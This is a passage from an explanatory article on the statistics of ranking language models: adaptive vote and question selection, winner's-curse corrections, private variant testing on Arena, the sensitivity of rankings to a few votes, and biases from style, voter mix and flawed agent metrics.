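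The method also uses a language model to predict, from the prompts and earlier results, which prompts will lead voters to clearly prefer one model, and it favours those prompts. Each bet corrects for how often the method chooses each prompt, so poor predictions can increase the number of votes needed but don't weaken the error guarantee. Finally, the method allows a higher error rate for pairs that would take many votes to separate.

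The table shows the quicksort version on three sets of existing comparisons. Agreement is the share of comparisons won by the higher-ranked model, averaged over pairs. A random order would score about 50%.

| Data | Models | Comparisons used | Agreement | Agreement of Bradley–Terry with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
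| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Much of the saving comes from skipping pairs. Forty-six models form 1,035 pairs, but merge sort, another sorting algorithm, needs at most 213 comparisons between models. With the same error rate for every pair, merge sort used 14.4% of the LMArena data, and varying the error rate reduced this to 9.7%. Choosing prompts instead of drawing them at random helped less, reducing the number of votes needed in only 57% to 59% of trials.

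The method always returns a complete order, with no ties or rank sets. This is a problem when voters' preferences form cycles, as they often did in these data. No order fits every result in a cycle, and a sorting algorithm that skips one of the pairs won't detect the conflict. The guarantee is only that the method will probably return the order that the same algorithm would produce if it knew every pair's true winner, and a different algorithm could produce another order.

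Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found that choosing questions adaptively has limited benefits. They estimate one model's accuracy with an interval that stays valid after every question, and use earlier models' results to predict which questions will narrow it fastest. In simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was best in every setting, and random choice was often competitive. One adaptive rule did much worse than random choice even when it was given the model's true chance of answering each question correctly, because it rarely chose some questions and this forced the bets used to construct the interval to stay small.

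Their method uses fewer questions by stopping once the interval is narrow enough, but it does not rank models. Comparing two such intervals would also lose the precision gained from giving both models the same questions.

Asking a narrower question can reduce the number of answers needed by more than choosing better prompts does. For example, a company may only need to know whether a model is in the top three. Khosravi and Huo stopped testing each model once that was clear. They classified all 395 models on the old leaderboard with 6.2% of the answers in a full MMLU run. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%, because more of them were close to the cutoff.

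Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, use even fewer answers. To find the top five of 15 models, they start with all 3,003 possible groups of five and bet against each one. As they rule groups out, they send new questions mainly to the models whose place in the top five is still in doubt. They can stop questioning a model and resume if its place becomes uncertain again. On six benchmarks, this took 35.5% to 38.4% fewer answers than Khosravi and Huo's method with early stopping.

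Asking only whether one particular model belongs in the top group reduced the number of answers needed by between 45.6% and 68.4%. If the fifth and sixth models are almost tied, identifying the whole top five may take an enormous number of answers, but a modest number can be enough to show that a model clearly better than both belongs in it.

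## Errors that the intervals leave out

Collecting more votes or questions of the same kind reduces the chance error that an interval measures, but it doesn't correct a statistical model that fits badly or a test that measures the wrong thing. An ordinary interval also doesn't account for how a score was chosen for publication, for example as the highest of several.

### The winner's overestimate

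The highest score in a table is usually too high, because a model is more likely to come first when its error is positive. For the ten equally good models with 500 questions each, the top score is too high by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or 2.8 percentage points. On average, the second-best score is too high by 1.00 standard error, and the worst is too low by 1.54. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and colleagues introduce RULER, which extends an earlier correction for the winner's score to every position in the table. They note that the bias arises even when nobody has seen the tasks in advance and each model takes the test only once.

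A developer gets the same boost by testing several equally good variants of a model and publishing the best result. The figures in the table are for the case where each variant answers its own 500 questions.

| Variants tested | Expected gain, in standard errors | Expected gain, in points | Chance that the usual 95% interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 78% |
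| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 28% |

If the variants answer the same questions and their errors have correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten variants with a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 2.8 points to 0.9.

### Corrected intervals for the winner

In "Inference on Winners", published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024, Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey derive intervals for the true score of whichever candidate came first. One of their methods uses the fact that the winner's score must be above the runner-up's. Let x be the winner's score, r the runner-up's and σ the winner's standard error. If the errors are independent and the winner's true score is θ, the chance that a winning score is at least x is

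[1 − Φ((x − θ) / σ)] / [1 − Φ((r − θ) / σ)]

The *conditional interval* runs from the θ that makes this chance 2.5% to the θ that makes it 97.5%. When the winner is far ahead, the denominator is close to 1, so the interval is almost the same as the usual one. After a narrow win, the interval can extend very far down, because even a much weaker model, if it won at all, would typically have won narrowly.

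*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) presents the authors' *hybrid interval* as a solution to this problem. The method first builds intervals that together contain every model's true score with, for example, 99.5% probability. It then uses the rest of the 5% error allowance to calculate a conditional interval that must stay inside the winner's first interval.

Suppose the best of ten models scores 83%, and every score has a standard error of 1.8 points.

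| 95% interval for the winner | Runner-up at 82% | Runner-up at 77% |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 79.5–86.5% | 79.5–86.5% |
| Simultaneous for all ten models | 78.0–88.0% | 78.0–88.0% |
| Conditional | 70.8–86.3% | 79.4–86.5% |
| Hybrid | 76.8–86.4% | 79.3–86.6% |

The simultaneous interval is the easiest to calculate, and it is valid for any model the analyst picks. But *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that such intervals stay just as long when the winner is obvious. The hybrid interval comes close to the usual one in that case but never matches it, because the first step uses up part of the error allowance.

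All these corrections require the unpublished variants' scores, or at least the number of variants. A reader who sees only the published variant knows neither. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) shows that the correction also depends on how strongly the hidden variants' scores are correlated, so knowing the number isn't enough. In its examples, 27 correlated variants require the same critical value as 5 to 19 independent ones.

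### Private testing on Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. They also collected votes from the site between January and March 2025, using prompts that asked who had trained each anonymous model. In the period before the release of Llama 4, replies from 27 models named Meta and replies from ten named Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

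Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models with errors of that size differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who always publishes the better of two such scores gains about 6 points on average from this noise, and the published interval doesn't allow for that gain.

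The larger dispute was about how much a developer gains by testing many variants. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average. A summary box in their paper gives 100 points for ten variants, which conflicts with the paper's text and appendix. Arena objected to an earlier claim of more than 100 points and put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

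Separating luck from real differences between variants removes much of the disagreement. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should gain about 14 points by luck. The paper's formula gives 17.7 because it uses an approximation that is too high for 50 variants. Both figures are fairly close to Arena's 11.

For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above their average, the measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant has 3,000 votes, sampling error accounts for only 6% of that variance. By the shrinkage formula, about 3 of the 50 points are then luck, and the other 47 reflect a variant that really wins more votes. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this real gain "is not a problem", since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

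This defends the scores' accuracy better than the ranking's fairness, since a developer with 27 attempts can overtake an equally capable one with a single attempt. Arena answered that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some providers knew they could test privately.

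Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If Arena keeps the old votes, the bias shrinks in proportion to their share of the total. A 14-point overestimate after 3,000 votes falls to 7 points after 3,000 more votes and to 1.4 points after 27,000 more. The scores are therefore least reliable at launch, when developers are most likely to announce a record.

### What Arena has changed

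Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release. The label stays until enough fresh votes have arrived. Arena's first plan applied only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure. It still allows developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

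The policy does address another problem from the Llama 4 release, which was that the model on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the leaderboard model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the public version. More votes in comparisons with the customized model would have made its rating more precise, but would not have shown how good the public model was. Arena now requires developers who offer a model before its release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

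### How few votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on a handful of unusual votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they use an approximation:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
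2. Estimate how much the gap between two models would change if each vote were removed.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the scores and check whether the order has changed.

The last step is exact, so any reversal the method reports is real. But the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also cause a reversal.

In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes was enough to swap the two versions of GPT-4 at the top. Both were surprising losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The table also shows how many votes it was enough to remove to change which models are in first place when models with overlapping intervals can share it.

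| Data | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.2%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

Surprising losses matter most because a vote's influence depends on the difference between the actual and predicted result. Suppose a leading model has 5,000 votes, and p × (1 − p) averages 0.2 across them. Removing one loss in a matchup it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.17 points. Removing two raises it by about a third of a point, which is small compared with the score's standard error of about 5.5 points. The two-vote result therefore suggests that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically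 tied, which their intervals would also show.

Worst-case removal differs from sampling error because a bootstrap draws votes at random and so rarely leaves out exactly the votes that matter most. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On all their other data sets, the leader stayed first in every trial.

Even a statistically clear lead can depend on a small share of the votes. If two models meet in n votes and one leads by z standard errors, removing about z × √n of its wins produces a tie. For a lead of three standard errors, that means removing 300 wins from 10,000 votes (3%), or 3,000 from a million (0.3%). For a given z, the percentage falls as the number of votes grows, so a small percentage is not in itself a sign of weak evidence.

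Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. Its smaller data set explains only a little of the difference, since overturning a lead of the same number of standard errors would require removing about four times as large a share of 3,355 votes as of 57,477. MT-bench also has only six models, and wide gaps between them could explain much of the rest.

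The check is most useful when some votes may be wrong. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's rankings. In another study they cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Ordinary intervals are calculated as if every vote were an honest opinion. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, but a filter can't catch every careless or dishonest voter. Analysts can use a list of the most influential votes to choose which ones to inspect.

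### When one score per model does not fit

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%, with 10,000 votes for each pair. The model gives all three the same score, and the 95% margin for the gap between any two is only 5.6 points. Yet each pair's own votes imply a gap of 70 points. More votes would shrink the margin without revealing the cycle. To find it, the analyst has to compare predicted and actual wins for each pair. Here the model predicts 5,000 wins for A over B, but A won 6,000, a difference of 20 standard errors.

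Differences between voters cause a similar problem. Suppose 60% of voters are programmers, who prefer A to B 70% of the time, and 40% are writers, who prefer B 70% of the time. A wins 54% of all votes and leads by 28 points. It leads by 147 points among programmers and trails by 147 among writers. If the proportions were reversed, B would lead by 28 points. The usual interval covers only the error in estimating the 28-point gap for the current mix of voters.

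Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users lean towards developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

A changing mix of tasks is a particular problem for models that are no longer on the site. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. An equal mix would give B 55% of the votes against D and a lead of 35 points, although B is 382 points ahead on the first kind of task and 241 behind on the second.

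In the simulation, most early tasks were of the first kind and most later ones were of the second. When D left halfway through, its score mainly reflected the tasks that suited it less, and the final order differed from the one produced when all four models stayed throughout. On the real site, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes by spring 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, but its reweighting of votes can't show how a retired model would have answered prompts it never received.

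The style of an answer can also affect votes separately from its content. In August 2024, Arena found that its ranking changed after it controlled for the length and formatting of answers. A simple version of this adjustment adds a term for style to the gap between two models:

gap = a − b + γ × (difference in style)

Here a and b are the models' scores and γ is the effect of style on votes. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style, which is useful to someone who doesn't care about formatting. But if longer answers are better because they contain more useful information, the adjustment removes part of a real advantage.

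The formula also assumes that style has the same effect everywhere. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard and went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model there while it studied the difference. In May 2026, it found two more biases in votes cast during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the earlier answers in the conversation. The first bias roughly cancels out if models appear on each side equally often, but the second can raise some developers' models above others. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to its statistical model. Until an analyst finds and corrects such a bias, collecting more votes only narrows the interval around a biased score.

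### A precise measure of the wrong thing

Even a perfectly fitted model ranks competitors only on what the data measure. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warned in 1996 that "no amount of fancy statistical footwork" can make up for unsuitable or unsound data. They doubted that differences in exam results or surgical deaths adequately reflected the quality of schools and hospitals, even after adjustment for pupils' and patients' backgrounds. They also warned that institutions might manipulate their data or change their behaviour to improve their rank.

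AI developers can do the latter by training on data that resemble the test. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena's users.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
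| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score did not improve. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't measure the effect on Arena's human votes. The objection is fair, although the paper reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's. The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can give more helpful answers without getting more factual questions right. Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on one measure of quality without improving on another.

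Arena found a simpler validity problem in its own leaderboard for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. One score measured how many turns an agent took to recover after a failed command. Only sessions with a failure counted, so agents got no credit for avoiding failures. An agent that failed on 1% of commands and took three turns to recover would score worse than one that failed on 20% and took one turn. Collecting more sessions would narrow the intervals around both scores without fixing this problem.

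In October 2026, Arena replaced this measure with one based on the number of failures per command, and many models changed rank. It had made a similar change in September to its score for how well agents respond to corrections. Before the September change, an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit for fixing them.
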